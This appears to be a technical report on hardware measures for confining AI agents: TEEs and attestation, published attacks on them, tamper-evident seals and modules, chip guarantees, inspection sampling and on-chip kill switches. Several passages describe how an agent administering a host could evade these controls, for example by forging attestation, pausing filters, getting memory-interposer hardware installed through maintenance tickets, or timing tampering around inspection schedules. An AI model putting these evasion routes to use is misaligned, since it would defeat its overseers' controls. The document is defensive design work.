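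The verifier can send a random number that must appear in the 64 bytes, which prevents the agent from reusing an old report. The protected machine can also include a fingerprint of its encryption key there. The verifier then knows that its connection ends inside the protected machine and not at a program run by the agent.

Attestation alone doesn't stop the agent from starting an altered filter, although the agent can't get a report with the approved fingerprint for it. To restrain the agent, somebody has to withhold something the filter needs until the report passes. For example, the plant owner could withhold a signing key and set the valves' controllers to reject any command not signed with it, so they would ignore commands from an altered filter.

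This arrangement removes the hypervisor and its administrator from the filter's trusted computing base. That base still includes the valve controllers, all the software in the protected machine, and AMD's chips, firmware and keys. Asad and colleagues also include whoever houses the server, because the design assumes that nobody tampers with the running hardware.

### Airlock

If the plant put the agent and the filter in the same protected machine, the chip would protect both from the host but wouldn't protect the filter from the agent. Airlock, which researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, therefore puts the agent and the filter in separate protected machines.

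The agent's machine has no network card or disk. Its two connections, one for network traffic and one for files, both lead to the supervisor's machine. Before the agent starts, each machine gives Arm's firmware a list of the machines it may share memory with. The firmware checks that the lists agree and then lets the agent's machine share memory only with the supervisor's. Neither the agent nor the host's administrator can change the lists afterwards.

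The supervisor's machine runs the OpenShell supervisor, which checks each connection and keeps the passwords, and a monitor that checks each file request. So even an agent that takes over its own machine's operating system still has to send its traffic through the supervisor.

Airlock registers its log with an outside Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the service has stored a record of it. If the agent later broke into the supervisor, it couldn't erase that record, though it might keep the last few seconds of file accesses out of the log.

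This design comes close to Anderson's first two requirements for a reference monitor, because the agent can't change or bypass the checks as long as the hardware and the supervisor's software aren't compromised. It doesn't meet his third, that the monitor be small enough to verify. The supervisor's machine runs a full Linux kernel, which is much larger than the Honeywell system that Anderson thought too large. Abdollahi and colleagues rely instead on giving the agent only a narrow interface to attack.

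To test how much Airlock slows an agent down, an agent ran 12 tasks, six times each, with and without it. The average task took 85.7 seconds without Airlock and 91.4 seconds with it, which is 7% longer. With the outside log, it took 95.0 seconds, 11% longer than without Airlock. The agent spent most of that time waiting for its model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran on OpenAI's servers. The work on the local machine took 33% longer. The overall figures are approximate because the number of steps the agent took varied by chance. On disk-heavy tasks, it happened to take fewer steps with Airlock and finished 4% sooner.

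Individual operations slowed down more. The connection between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than a connection within one machine. Most file operations were at most 14% slower, but small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long. Waiting for the log delayed each new encrypted connection by an average of 259 milliseconds. That delay wouldn't matter for an agent that schedules batches, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 39 cm in that time.

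Abdollahi and colleagues couldn't test Airlock on the hardware it was designed for, because nobody was selling processors with Arm's CCA yet. They checked its functions in an emulator and its speed on a cheap board that imitates the protections in software. The timings are therefore estimates, and neither test shows that a real chip would withstand an attack by the agent. To hide the signals between the two machines from the host, the full design also needs an interrupt controller that they expect in future chips. Versions for Intel and AMD chips would need those companies' cooperation.

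Airlock's guarantees do not cover physical attacks, flaws in the chip or its firmware, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent, or misuse of services that the policy allows. Airlock reduces but does not eliminate hidden signalling between the agent's machine and the host, so an AI that controls both might pass information out without going through the supervisor.

A related system already runs on chips that companies can buy. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses Intel TDX and an Nvidia graphics processor to turn each user request into a list of expected actions and block any others. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time. But the design assumes that the models come from trusted sources and that an attacker can only feed the models misleading material. The results are therefore weaker evidence about an agent that is itself trying to escape.

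### What attestation proves

When a company says that its agent passes every answer through a safety filter, its customers can't see whether that's true. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that lets customers check without seeing the company's private agent (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026).

The filter is part of a program *f* whose code is public. The company runs *f* in a TEE and then loads its agent into it. When a customer sends a request *x* and gets an answer *r*, the attestation contains the fingerprint of *f* and the value *H*(*x*, *r*). If both match what the customer computes, then *f* received that request and produced that answer.

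Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code in 10 trials, the attestation in 100 and the answer in 100, and the check caught every change. Filtering and answering took 25–38% longer with the TEE than without it, and each attestation added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour (about $140 a month), compared with $0.0104 an hour (about $8 a month) for an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

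The attestation doesn't show that the filter works. In the same study, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a customer could hold a valid proof for a filter that misses nearly half of it. The filter's code also has to be public, which lets a dishonest developer practise getting past it. The filter model ran on an outside service, so the attestation covers the program that called the service, but the customer has to trust the service's reply.

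The agent and the filter also share one protected area. If *f* has a flaw that lets the agent run commands there, the agent can bypass the filter without changing the fingerprint. Jin and colleagues suggest loading only agents that consist of text instructions. Airlock's separate machines address the same problem for agents that need to run programs. Jin and colleagues used Amazon's TEE, which relies on Amazon's hypervisor, so it wouldn't protect the filter from an AI that administered Amazon's servers at the hypervisor level.

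Asad and colleagues note that a measurement identifies a program but does not show how the program will behave. It also covers only the program as it was at launch. If the plant agent broke into the filter an hour later, a new report would still contain the approved fingerprint. Similarly, a report that identified an AI model's weights would show the owner which model the server had loaded, but not whether the model was honest.

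If an AI wrote the filter, attestation proves only that the AI's version is running, including any trap door in it. People would have to review the code and compute the expected fingerprint on a computer that the AI doesn't control. Otherwise the AI could supply the fingerprint of a program that nobody had reviewed. The software also has to compile to the same bytes every time, since even a different date in the file would change the fingerprint.

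### Attacks that need only control of the host

All these guarantees assume that the chip works as its maker describes. In 2026, researchers showed several times that an attacker who controlled only the host's software could break them. An AI that manages the server would have the same access.

The most serious problem for attestation involves AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. AMD designed its signing keys so that a weakness in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. In simplified form, each chip has a secret root seed *S*, and the key for firmware version *v* comes from applying a one-way function 255 − *v* times to *S*. Anyone who has the key for one version can compute the keys for older versions but not newer ones, while anyone who has *S* can compute the keys for all versions.

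In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root seed without physical access to the hardware. They needed control of the host and its stored firmware, which an administrator can have remotely. With the seed, an attacker can forge valid reports from that chip for any firmware version. In the plant, the agent could show the owner a valid report for the approved filter while running a different one.

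AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. That flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture. A verifier can normally protect itself by accepting only recent firmware, but here the attacker can claim any version. AMD's certificates do distinguish its product lines, so a cautious verifier could refuse all reports from Milan chips.

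Researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked in April 2026. It exploits the links between parts of AMD's processors and, according to Tom's Hardware, succeeded every time. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* treats weaknesses in these links as a new class of vulnerability. *StackWarp* (2026) describes another software attack on AMD's chips. TDXRay, by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google, targets Intel's chips.

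| Finding | Products | Protection lost | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-seed extraction | AMD EPYC Milan | Integrity of attestation | No action needed, because it relies on a known flaw |
| Fabricked | AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | Secrecy and integrity, including attestation | Updates |
| StackWarp | AMD Zen processors with SEV-SNP | Integrity | Updates |
| TDXRay | Intel TDX | Secrecy of some data | Programs inside the TEE can prevent the leak |

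Shen and Qin report that AMD issued updates for flaws such as Fabricked and StackWarp, and raised the version numbers so that verifiers can tell patched chips from unpatched ones. An AI that administers the host might never install the update, but it couldn't hide that from an owner who requires the new version number, unless it could also forge attestation reports.

Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says developers can prevent the leak by following its guidance on side channels, which are unintended clues such as timing. AMD's *TDXRay* says the techniques are known and documented, and that SEV-SNP isn't meant to prevent them. So the plant can't assume its filter is safe just because it runs in a TEE. Its programmers have to make sure the filter's timing and memory use don't depend on its secrets.

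A leak could also expose the filter's signing key to the agent. The agent could then sign its own valve commands, and the controllers would accept them without the filter's approval. The owner would have to cancel the key and issue a new one.

Patches also help only after someone has reported a flaw. Abdollahi and colleagues describe agents as experts at exploiting security defects, and an agent that administers a host could find a new flaw before the vendor does.

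### Attacks that need a device on the memory

Another group of attacks needs a small device between the processor and its memory modules. The attacker usually needs administrative control of the host's software as well.

Researchers published three of these attacks in 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM affected servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) then described an attack on servers with the newer DDR5. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) disclosed another attack on DDR5 servers in September 2026.

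| Finding | Products | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Secrecy |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Secrecy and integrity |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Secrecy; on Intel, also the integrity of attestation |
| DDRop | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 | Integrity; on TDX, also secrecy and attestation |

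TEE.fail also affected Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which run most AI models. Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work on a graphics processor with no TEE protection. An owner who relied on that check could believe a model was running in a protected environment when it wasn't.

These attacks are now cheap. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues carried out their attack for under $1,000 using second-hand parts. Shen and Qin describe Battering RAM's device as low-cost. The parts for each DDRop device cost $159 when the devices are made in batches of ten, not counting design and assembly.

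DDRop is particularly worrying because someone can install the device in minutes, and the attacker can then do everything else from the host's software. Intel offers a stricter memory setting that limits interference between protected machines. But De Meulemeester and colleagues found that even with this setting, whoever runs the host could start their own machine and make it pass as an approved one.

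Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on WireTap and Battering RAM, that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said the same about TEE.fail. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that no update could change how its current processors encrypt memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it.

The companies' reply is accurate, since they never claimed that their designs would stop someone who can open the server. Still, in response to an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a memory check at start-up, and its result appears in the attestation. Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades checks made only at start-up. For now, the owner has to supply the physical protection that the chip lacks, such as an enclosure that detects when it is opened.

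### Tying trust to guarded premises

An attestation shows which code a chip loaded, but not where the chip is. An operator could tell customers that their work runs in a guarded data centre while running it on a server at home, with a device attached to the server's memory. Several proposals aim to verify the chip's location as well.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the processor's report with one from a separate security chip, which the cloud company has certified. If the two match, the verifier knows the work is running on one of that company's machines. The researchers built a version for Intel TDX on Google's cloud.

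*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the second chip. Each processor with a TEE has a unique number, and the organisation that guards the server signs a certificate for that number. The verifier checks that the number in the attestation matches the one in the certificate. This check added about 5 milliseconds. The organisation can cancel the certificate when it sells a server or suspects tampering, without waiting for the processor's maker.

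There are other ways to establish where a chip is or who owns or operates it. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, whose members keep a shared register of chips and their locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and evidence such as a visit by a member. Intel has proposed certificates of ownership for its own chips, and AMD can give a cloud company signing keys that identify the company.

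A certificate of a server's location is only as useful as the physical security at that location. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's servers, and leaves the organisation to manage that risk. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company wouldn't attack its own servers because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. That is reasonable for a company, but it doesn't cover an AI agent that the company uses to run its data centre, because the agent may pursue a task without regard to the company's reputation.

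Proof of location also doesn't protect against an AI that extracts a key from a guarded server by software alone. If an AI administered a guarded server with a Milan chip and obtained the chip's root seed, the reports it forged would carry the chip's real ID number. They would match the organisation's certificate, and the owner would have no reason to cancel that certificate.

### An AI that administers the host

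If the chip has no flaw that the plant agent can exploit, the agent can't read the filter's signing key, change its program or forge its commands. But it can still pause or delete the filter, or delay its messages. Asad and colleagues point out that no TEE can guarantee that a program keeps running when an adversary controls the power switch.

Whether pausing a protected program is dangerous depends on what the program does. If the valves move only on commands the filter has signed, pausing the filter also stops the agent's commands. Similarly, in Airlock, an agent loses its network and files if its supervisor stops. But if the plant moved its 180 °C stop program into a protected machine on the agent's server, the agent could pause the program and the heating would stay on.

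The plant can fix this by having the protected program send the heater signed permission to run every few seconds. A switch at the heater would cut the power when permission stopped arriving, just as a closed-circuit emergency stop cuts the power when its circuit is broken. Each permission would need an expiry time so that the agent couldn't save some for later. If permission lasted five seconds, pausing the program would gain the agent at most five seconds of heating. The switch would also need its own clock, which the agent couldn't set.

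The temperature reading needs protection too, because it reaches the program through the agent's host. A sensor that signs its readings would stop the agent from falsifying them in transit, as long as the agent couldn't change the sensor's settings. Newer AMD processors can also connect a protected machine directly to a device that proves its identity.

The TEE protects the filter from the agent, but it doesn't confine an agent that runs on the host. That agent can use the host's network and disks without going through the supervisor. The plant's owner therefore has to keep every important password and key inside a protected machine and make sure that no valve accepts commands by another route.

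### An AI that can also reach the server

The risk is much greater if the AI can get a technician or a maintenance robot to open the server. One brief visit, combined with administrative access, could give it what DDRop requires. The technician wouldn't need to know about the plan, because a ticket to replace a memory module looks like ordinary maintenance. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery as a possible route, which matters if the AI orders the parts.

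The plant's owner couldn't detect such an attack on an Intel TDX server by requesting a new attestation, because the AI could forge it. People would have to inspect the hardware. It would be better to keep the server in a locked room that the AI's robots can't enter, and to have its memory bought and installed by someone who doesn't take instructions from the AI, even indirectly. The owner could also give secrets only to particular chips known to be in a secure place, a measure that Chuang and colleagues describe.

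Better memory encryption would help, but it may take years. An older version of Intel's SGX for personal computers resisted attacks like TEE.fail and Battering RAM. According to Sakurai, Intel discontinued it partly because of its performance, and waiting for a robust replacement isn't realistic.

If the plant has to buy a server, guard it and keep the agent from maintaining it, the agent doesn't need to administer it either. The owner could give the agent no account on the server and run the filter there as an ordinary program, without relying on a TEE. A TEE is more useful when the owner can't choose who administers the host, for example when renting servers from a cloud company that uses its own AI to run them.

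## Tamper-evident and tamper-responding hardware

A locked room protects the plant's filter server only while the lock holds and nobody with a key misuses it. Owners can add hardware that shows whether someone has opened a cabinet, or that reacts as someone opens it. This hardware guards the parts that limit an AI's commands, such as a relay, a safety controller or a signing key, against physical access, but it doesn't limit the commands itself.

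### Seals, sensors and erased keys

As Johnston explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), a lock only delays an intruder, while a seal leaves evidence that someone got in. A seal can be easy to break, as long as it is hard to repair. There are also enclosures that respond to interference.

Suppose the plant puts a numbered wire seal on its safety controller's cabinet, so that anyone opening the door has to cut the seal. If the agent's maintenance robot cuts it and alters the wiring inside, the seal triggers no response until a person inspects it, and the plant may run without a working trip until then. A seal is therefore not an enforcement point. Security Laboratories (2020) adds that the inspector must know exactly what to look for.

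An enclosure lined with sensors can react to tampering immediately. A thin conductor zigzags through its walls, and a circuit inside continuously measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts or drills the wall. In *Part II*, the technical volume of a proposal for securing AI chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe further sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and voltage disturbances. A battery keeps the sensors working if the power fails.

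A hardware security module is a small computer in such an enclosure. It stores cryptographic keys and signs messages with them without ever releasing them. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes modules wrapped in a foil that detects mechanical or chemical intrusion and triggers the erasure of sensitive data. If the plant kept its filter's signing key in such a module, a robot that broke it open would find the key erased. Because the valves accept only signed commands, they would then stop responding to the agent.

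Erasing the key is safe only if the equipment goes to a safe state without it. If the plant's stop command needed a signature from the same key, anything that set off the tamper sensors would also disable the stop, whether a robot did it on purpose or a technician dropped the module. The plant should therefore require the key to keep running, but not to shut down.

Some designs use a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences, for example in a conductor inside the enclosure's walls. Opening the enclosure changes the conductor, so the circuit can no longer derive the correct key. This approach needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key can take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in about a millisecond, so designers may need both.

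Tamper protection does not restrain an AI with administrative access. A security module signs whatever an authorised account submits. If the plant agent has such an account, it can get signatures for any valve command without touching the enclosure or learning the key. The owner has to give the only signing account to the filter and keep the agent from administering the module.

### The levels of FIPS 140-3

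FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian government standard for hardware and software that handles cryptographic keys. Accredited laboratories test each product, which receives one of four levels. AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), part of a guide for the chip company's customers, summarises the physical requirements. Each level adds requirements to those of the level below.

| Level | Physical protection |
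|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and materials that hide the internal workings from view |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that detects tampering at its covers and doors and immediately erases unprotected keys; identifiable seals; features or tests for abnormal operating conditions |
| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults |

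A Level 2 product only reveals tampering, so it relies on inspections. A Level 3 product responds when someone opens a cover, but only Level 4 requires a response wherever the intruder breaks in. The plant would want Level 4 for a module that a robot could carry to a workshop.

NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) warns that meeting the standard isn't enough to ensure that a particular module is secure. The standard addresses attacks by hackers, political activists and economic competitors, and mainly aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. An AI agent that runs a plant may already have tools, robots and a maintenance budget, which would make an attack cheaper for it than for an outsider.

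In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how their sensors work, so outsiders have had little chance to look for flaws. The lack of a public break therefore leaves the devices' security unknown, as Anderson said of failed break-ins.

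### What the seal tests found

Seals have had much more public testing, and they did badly. Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years trying to defeat them. A seal counted as defeated if the team could take it off and put it back, or replace it with a counterfeit, without the usual inspection detecting it.

The team defeated all 94 seals in an early study, Johnston and Garcia's *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, added 198 more seals with the same result. By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals closely and about 200 others in less detail. It could defeat every one, as Johnston (2006) reported in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*. These are the results for the fastest attack on each of the 244:

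| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Half of the 244 seals protected very important things, and 46 were in use somewhere for nuclear safeguards. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds, on average, to the time needed to defeat a seal. Electronic seals did no better than simple mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when they could see damage on the seal.

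The attack times are for one well-practised person, and the practice often took much longer than devising the attack. The evidence that inspectors would miss the tampering also varies in strength. The team ran rigorous blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals for only 7% of its 393 attacks, and informal blind tests for another 7%. For 52%, users or inspectors accepted a demonstration or a briefing as proof. For the remaining 34%, the team had no users to ask and relied on its own judgement. So "all defeated" means that a skilled person could probably get past each seal, but it doesn't measure how often a real inspector would be fooled.

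These results are also twenty years old. The team later worked at Argonne National Laboratory, where a page by the Vulnerability Assessment Team describes how many widely used seals, including electronic and fibre-optic ones, were defeated by quick methods that almost anyone could use. Newer seals may be better, but a plant owner could learn that only from test results, not from the price.

Much of the weakness comes from how people use seals. Johnston's team found simple, inexpensive countermeasures for 60% of its attacks and harder but feasible ones for another 27%. Most involve installing or checking the seal differently. For example, inspectors rarely have an untouched seal for comparison, and few train on tampered ones. But the team reports that users almost never made the simple changes.

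Johnston also proposed a better design, which works like a key-erasing module. An ordinary seal has to store evidence that someone opened it, and an intruder can hide or erase that evidence. His "anti-evidence" seals store a secret whose presence shows that nobody has opened them, and they erase it when they detect an intrusion. The intruder then has no evidence to hide and would have to guess the secret to make the seal seem unopened. If the secret is four bytes long, each guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of being right.

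One prototype seal, which cost less than $8 in parts, goes inside the container and displays a code that depends on the time of opening. Only someone who has the original key can work out the correct code. The inspector has to report the code to headquarters, so headquarters also learns whether the inspector really looked. This matters when an AI arranges inspections, because it is easy to record a seal as checked without checking it.

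### How many devices to inspect

A data centre may have too many devices to inspect them all, so its owner checks a random sample. Let *N* be the number of devices, *K* the number that someone has altered, *n* the number inspected, and *p* the chance that the inspector recognises tampering on an altered device. Each altered device then has a chance of *pn*/*N* of being found, and the chance of finding at least one is about

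*P* = 1 − (1 − *pn*/*N*)ᴷ.

The table applies this to a data centre with 10,000 devices, of which the owner inspects 300.

| Altered devices | Tampering that inspectors recognise | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 95% |
| 100 | Half | 78% |
| 10 | All | 26% |
| 1 | All | 3% |
| 1 | Half | 1.5% |

Even a mediocre seal is useful against large-scale cheating. Suppose inspectors check a random 300 of 10,000 chips, and each seal reveals tampering only half the time. Someone who has altered 100 of the chips then has a 78% chance of being caught in the first round of inspections. At ten minutes per chip, checking 300 takes 50 hours, while checking all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700.

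But if altering one device is enough to do harm, the same inspection will almost certainly miss that device. Even with perfect seals and a new random sample every month, the owner would have only a 31% chance of finding it within a year.

The plant's safety controller is a device of this kind. The owner knows which cabinet matters, so an inspector can check it every time, and the chance of discovery is then *p*. Checking more often shortens the time before a discovery, but it may not raise *p*, because a skilful replacement that fools an inspector once will probably fool the same inspector again. A different kind of check, such as testing the trip itself, is more likely to find what the seal inspection missed.

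Inspectors can also raise false alarms. In an experiment that Johnston describes, volunteers who examined clay impressions made in the ancient manner were wrong almost a third of the time. They called too many impressions fake, although they knew that fakes were rare. If inspectors in the data centre wrongly suspect 1% of untouched devices, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms. It would also produce about three real ones if 100 devices have been altered. After enough false alarms, staff may start to explain away the real ones.

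### Guarantees built into AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a checking device to each AI chip. The proposal, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees or flexHEGs, is meant to let a government or company prove that it has kept to an agreement about training AI models without showing its rivals how its models work. Its main concern is large-scale cheating. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work.

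In this design, a guarantee processor monitors how the chip is used and checks that use against agreed rules, while a secure enclosure protects both the chip and the processor from physical tampering. The guarantee processor would be small, with a public design, so that distrustful parties could examine it. It therefore comes closer to meeting Anderson's third requirement than most of the software described earlier.

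For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne put the guarantee processor on the data path to the chip and call it an interlock. All data and instructions must pass through it, so it can inspect them or hold them back. It also encrypts the chip's output and controls which other chips get the keys to read it, and therefore which chips can work together. The design doesn't require the chip's internal workings to be trustworthy.

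The interlock is like the relay between the plant agent and the feed valve, except that the guarantee processor runs programs that its overseers expect to update.

Building an interlock into the network card, which carries data between servers, avoids redesigning the AI chip. Nvidia's H100 chip moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second to and from memory but only about 128 towards the wider network, so the card has much less data to process. To monitor what neighbouring chips exchange over faster direct links, the card would also have to read the chips' memory. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting those links would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all memory traffic about 11%.

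Petrie and Aarne show how interlocks could count the arithmetic operations used to produce a model, a rough measure of its capability. To prevent double counting, each interlock keeps a separate count for every chip and attaches the whole list to the data it sends. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's list then shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in all. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

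Someone could try to hide earlier work by feeding its results back in as new data. The interlocks would therefore record a fingerprint of all incoming data, and the system would delay any data that an auditor had not vouched for.

### Why evidence is enough for some promises

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on what the chip's owner promises. Suppose a developer claims that it stayed below a computing limit last year. Inspectors can check the chips' records and examine a sample of enclosures. If breaking the limit would have meant altering thousands of chips, the inspectors would very probably find some of them, so a developer that wants to keep its cheating secret has good reason not to try. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for this use.

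A promise about the future needs more than tamper evidence, because the developer could openly break it, remove the guarantee processors and use the chips without limits. Broken seals would prove what had happened, but the developer would still have the chips. The enclosure therefore has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can get past the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne's options include a stored electric charge that burns out the chip and one-time switches spread throughout its circuits.

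Likewise, evidence of tampering may deter an AI that expects people to find it and restrict the AI afterwards, but not one that expects to finish its task before anyone looks. One successful change to the plant's safety controller could lead to an accident the same day, so its owner needs an enclosure that responds to tampering.

A tamper response that destroys equipment is dangerous if an AI can trigger it. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the destruction mechanism completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. Otherwise, an AI that broke into the guarantee processors could destroy every chip in a data centre.

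The proposal is aimed at developers and states, but it would also restrict an AI that administered the servers. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only when enough approved parties have signed them, so an administrator's password alone wouldn't be sufficient. The chips could also stop working unless they received an approved update about every three months.

Limiting how much computing a model can use does little to restrict what the model does with it. A guarantee processor that counts operations can't distinguish a safe valve command from a dangerous one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could review the chip's records for disguised work. That would add an AI to the trusted computing base, and the owner would have to ask whether that AI would report a model like itself.

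### How close the hardware is

Existing enclosures don't easily fit AI chips. An Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without leaving a way in for tools. A shared enclosure for many chips is quicker to design, but nobody should open it for repairs. If each chip had a 5% chance of failing in a given year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a 97.5% chance of at least one failure that year. Designers could include spare chips to cover failures. However, a single breach would expose every chip in the rack.

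Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but say the cost per device is hard to estimate. If it is high, even a state could afford to alter one chip but not thousands.

By April 2025, a prototype guarantee processor measured a chip's power use in detail, which can help show what kind of work the chip is doing. Because it only measures from outside, it can't hold back an instruction as an interlock would.

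Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to add them to their leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete for the most advanced work. By that estimate, even if chipmakers had started in April 2025, both steps would be complete around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Devices added to existing chips could be ready sooner but would be easier to separate from them.

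Chipmakers are adding physical protection to smaller chips. According to ServeTheHome (2026), AMD told the Hot Chips conference that it now plans for attackers who tap the connections inside "physical AI" systems or swap the systems' network, storage and accelerator cards. In September 2026, after an outside researcher reported an optical attack on some of its older programmable chips, AMD advised owners at higher risk of physical attack to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responding enclosures (*Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, 2026).

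On 12 November AMD announced chips with some of this protection built in. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a reprint of the press release, describes the three Versal TR devices. Each has a sensor-equipped layer of silicon bonded across the back of the main chip, through which attackers could otherwise observe or disturb the circuits. If someone damages or removes the layer, the chip won't start. The devices also detect sudden voltage changes, including those on two supply lines at once.

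AMD intends these chips for uses such as industrial infrastructure, defence and network equipment. They could run the plant's filter or a robot's safety monitor. The fastest performs up to 369 trillion simple operations a second, less than a fifth of Petrie and Aarne's figure for an H100, so they don't replace the chips that train large models. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028. Until then, customers can develop their products on ordinary versions of the chips, but outside researchers can't test the new protection.

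Preventing a chip from starting is useful against someone who steals or modifies it while it is switched off. A plant controller may run for months without restarting, so its owner would also want an alarm or cut-off that works while it is running. If the chip does not start, the valves still need springs to close them.

### If the AI runs the inspections

A seal reveals tampering only if someone inspects it, so its trusted computing base includes the inspector, the inspection schedule, the records and any cameras. An agent that handles a plant's paperwork may control most of these without physical access.

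The inspection schedule is easy to overlook. If the AI chooses which 300 devices to inspect, or learns the list in advance, it can confine its changes to the other 9,700. The chance of discovery then falls from 95% to zero, however good the seals are. The inspector should draw the sample on the day of the inspection, using dice or another method that the AI can't predict.

If inspections take place every three months, someone who tampers at a random moment has six weeks on average before the next one. An AI that knows the dates can act just after an inspection and have the full three months. If it can also postpone inspections, for example because production is behind, it can have longer. Unannounced inspections remove this advantage, provided the AI doesn't manage the inspector's calendar or travel.

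Inspectors compare a seal's number with a record, and some also compare photographs. If the AI can edit those records, a replacement seal may pass as the original. A paper list that the inspector keeps off site would prevent this. The plant would also need to keep the secrets of anti-evidence seals off site, since an AI with access to them could report the right codes for seals that nobody had checked. If an electronic reader runs on software the AI maintains, the inspector should examine the seal by eye before looking at the reader.

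Petrie and Aarne suggest combining seals with round-the-clock cameras, which most data centres already have. As with logs, at least one camera should record to a machine on which the AI has no account, and someone has to watch the recordings.

Another proposal is for each chip to regularly send an "all OK" message, and for people to investigate any chip that stops sending it. Emergency stops work on the same closed-circuit principle, in which a break in the circuit stops the machine. However, an AI that ran the monitoring system could forge the missing messages. To prevent that, each chip could sign its messages with a key that tampering erases, and a computer outside the AI's control could check the signatures.

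Key erasure depends least on inspectors, because the module destroys the key whether or not anyone is watching. But the plant then has a module that no longer works and valves that won't move, and the agent may report the module as faulty and file a work order for a replacement. If a technician installs a new module and loads the key without asking why the old one erased it, the tampering has delayed the agent by only a few hours. The plant should store the spare key where the agent can't order its release, and open the old module's enclosure to check for damage before anyone loads the key into a new one.

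## Separate hardware for cutting off computation, network and power

Seals and enclosures protect the parts of a safeguard, but they can't stop an AI that is already doing something dangerous. People can stop it by cutting off something it needs, such as the chips it runs on, its network connection or its electricity. The cut-off can be a circuit on the chip, a separate processor in the server, a breaker in the building or a switch at the power company. Cut-offs farther from the chip generally stop more unrelated work and take longer to use.

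### A stop circuit on the chip

Disabling the graphics processors that run an AI model stops the model. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a senior thesis at Princeton University, presents a design for a small circuit inside the processor that stops or slows computation when a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a command. The circuit has no software interface, so an AI with administrative access to the server cannot turn it off through a setting or account.

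The command is a 64-byte message. The circuit picks it out of the data that the processor writes to memory, at a point hidden from both the operating system and the model. It uses a secret key stored on the chip to check that the sender holds the same key. It also keeps a counter so that it can reject any message it has already accepted. Without the counter, an AI could record a valid command to resume work and send it again after a shutdown.

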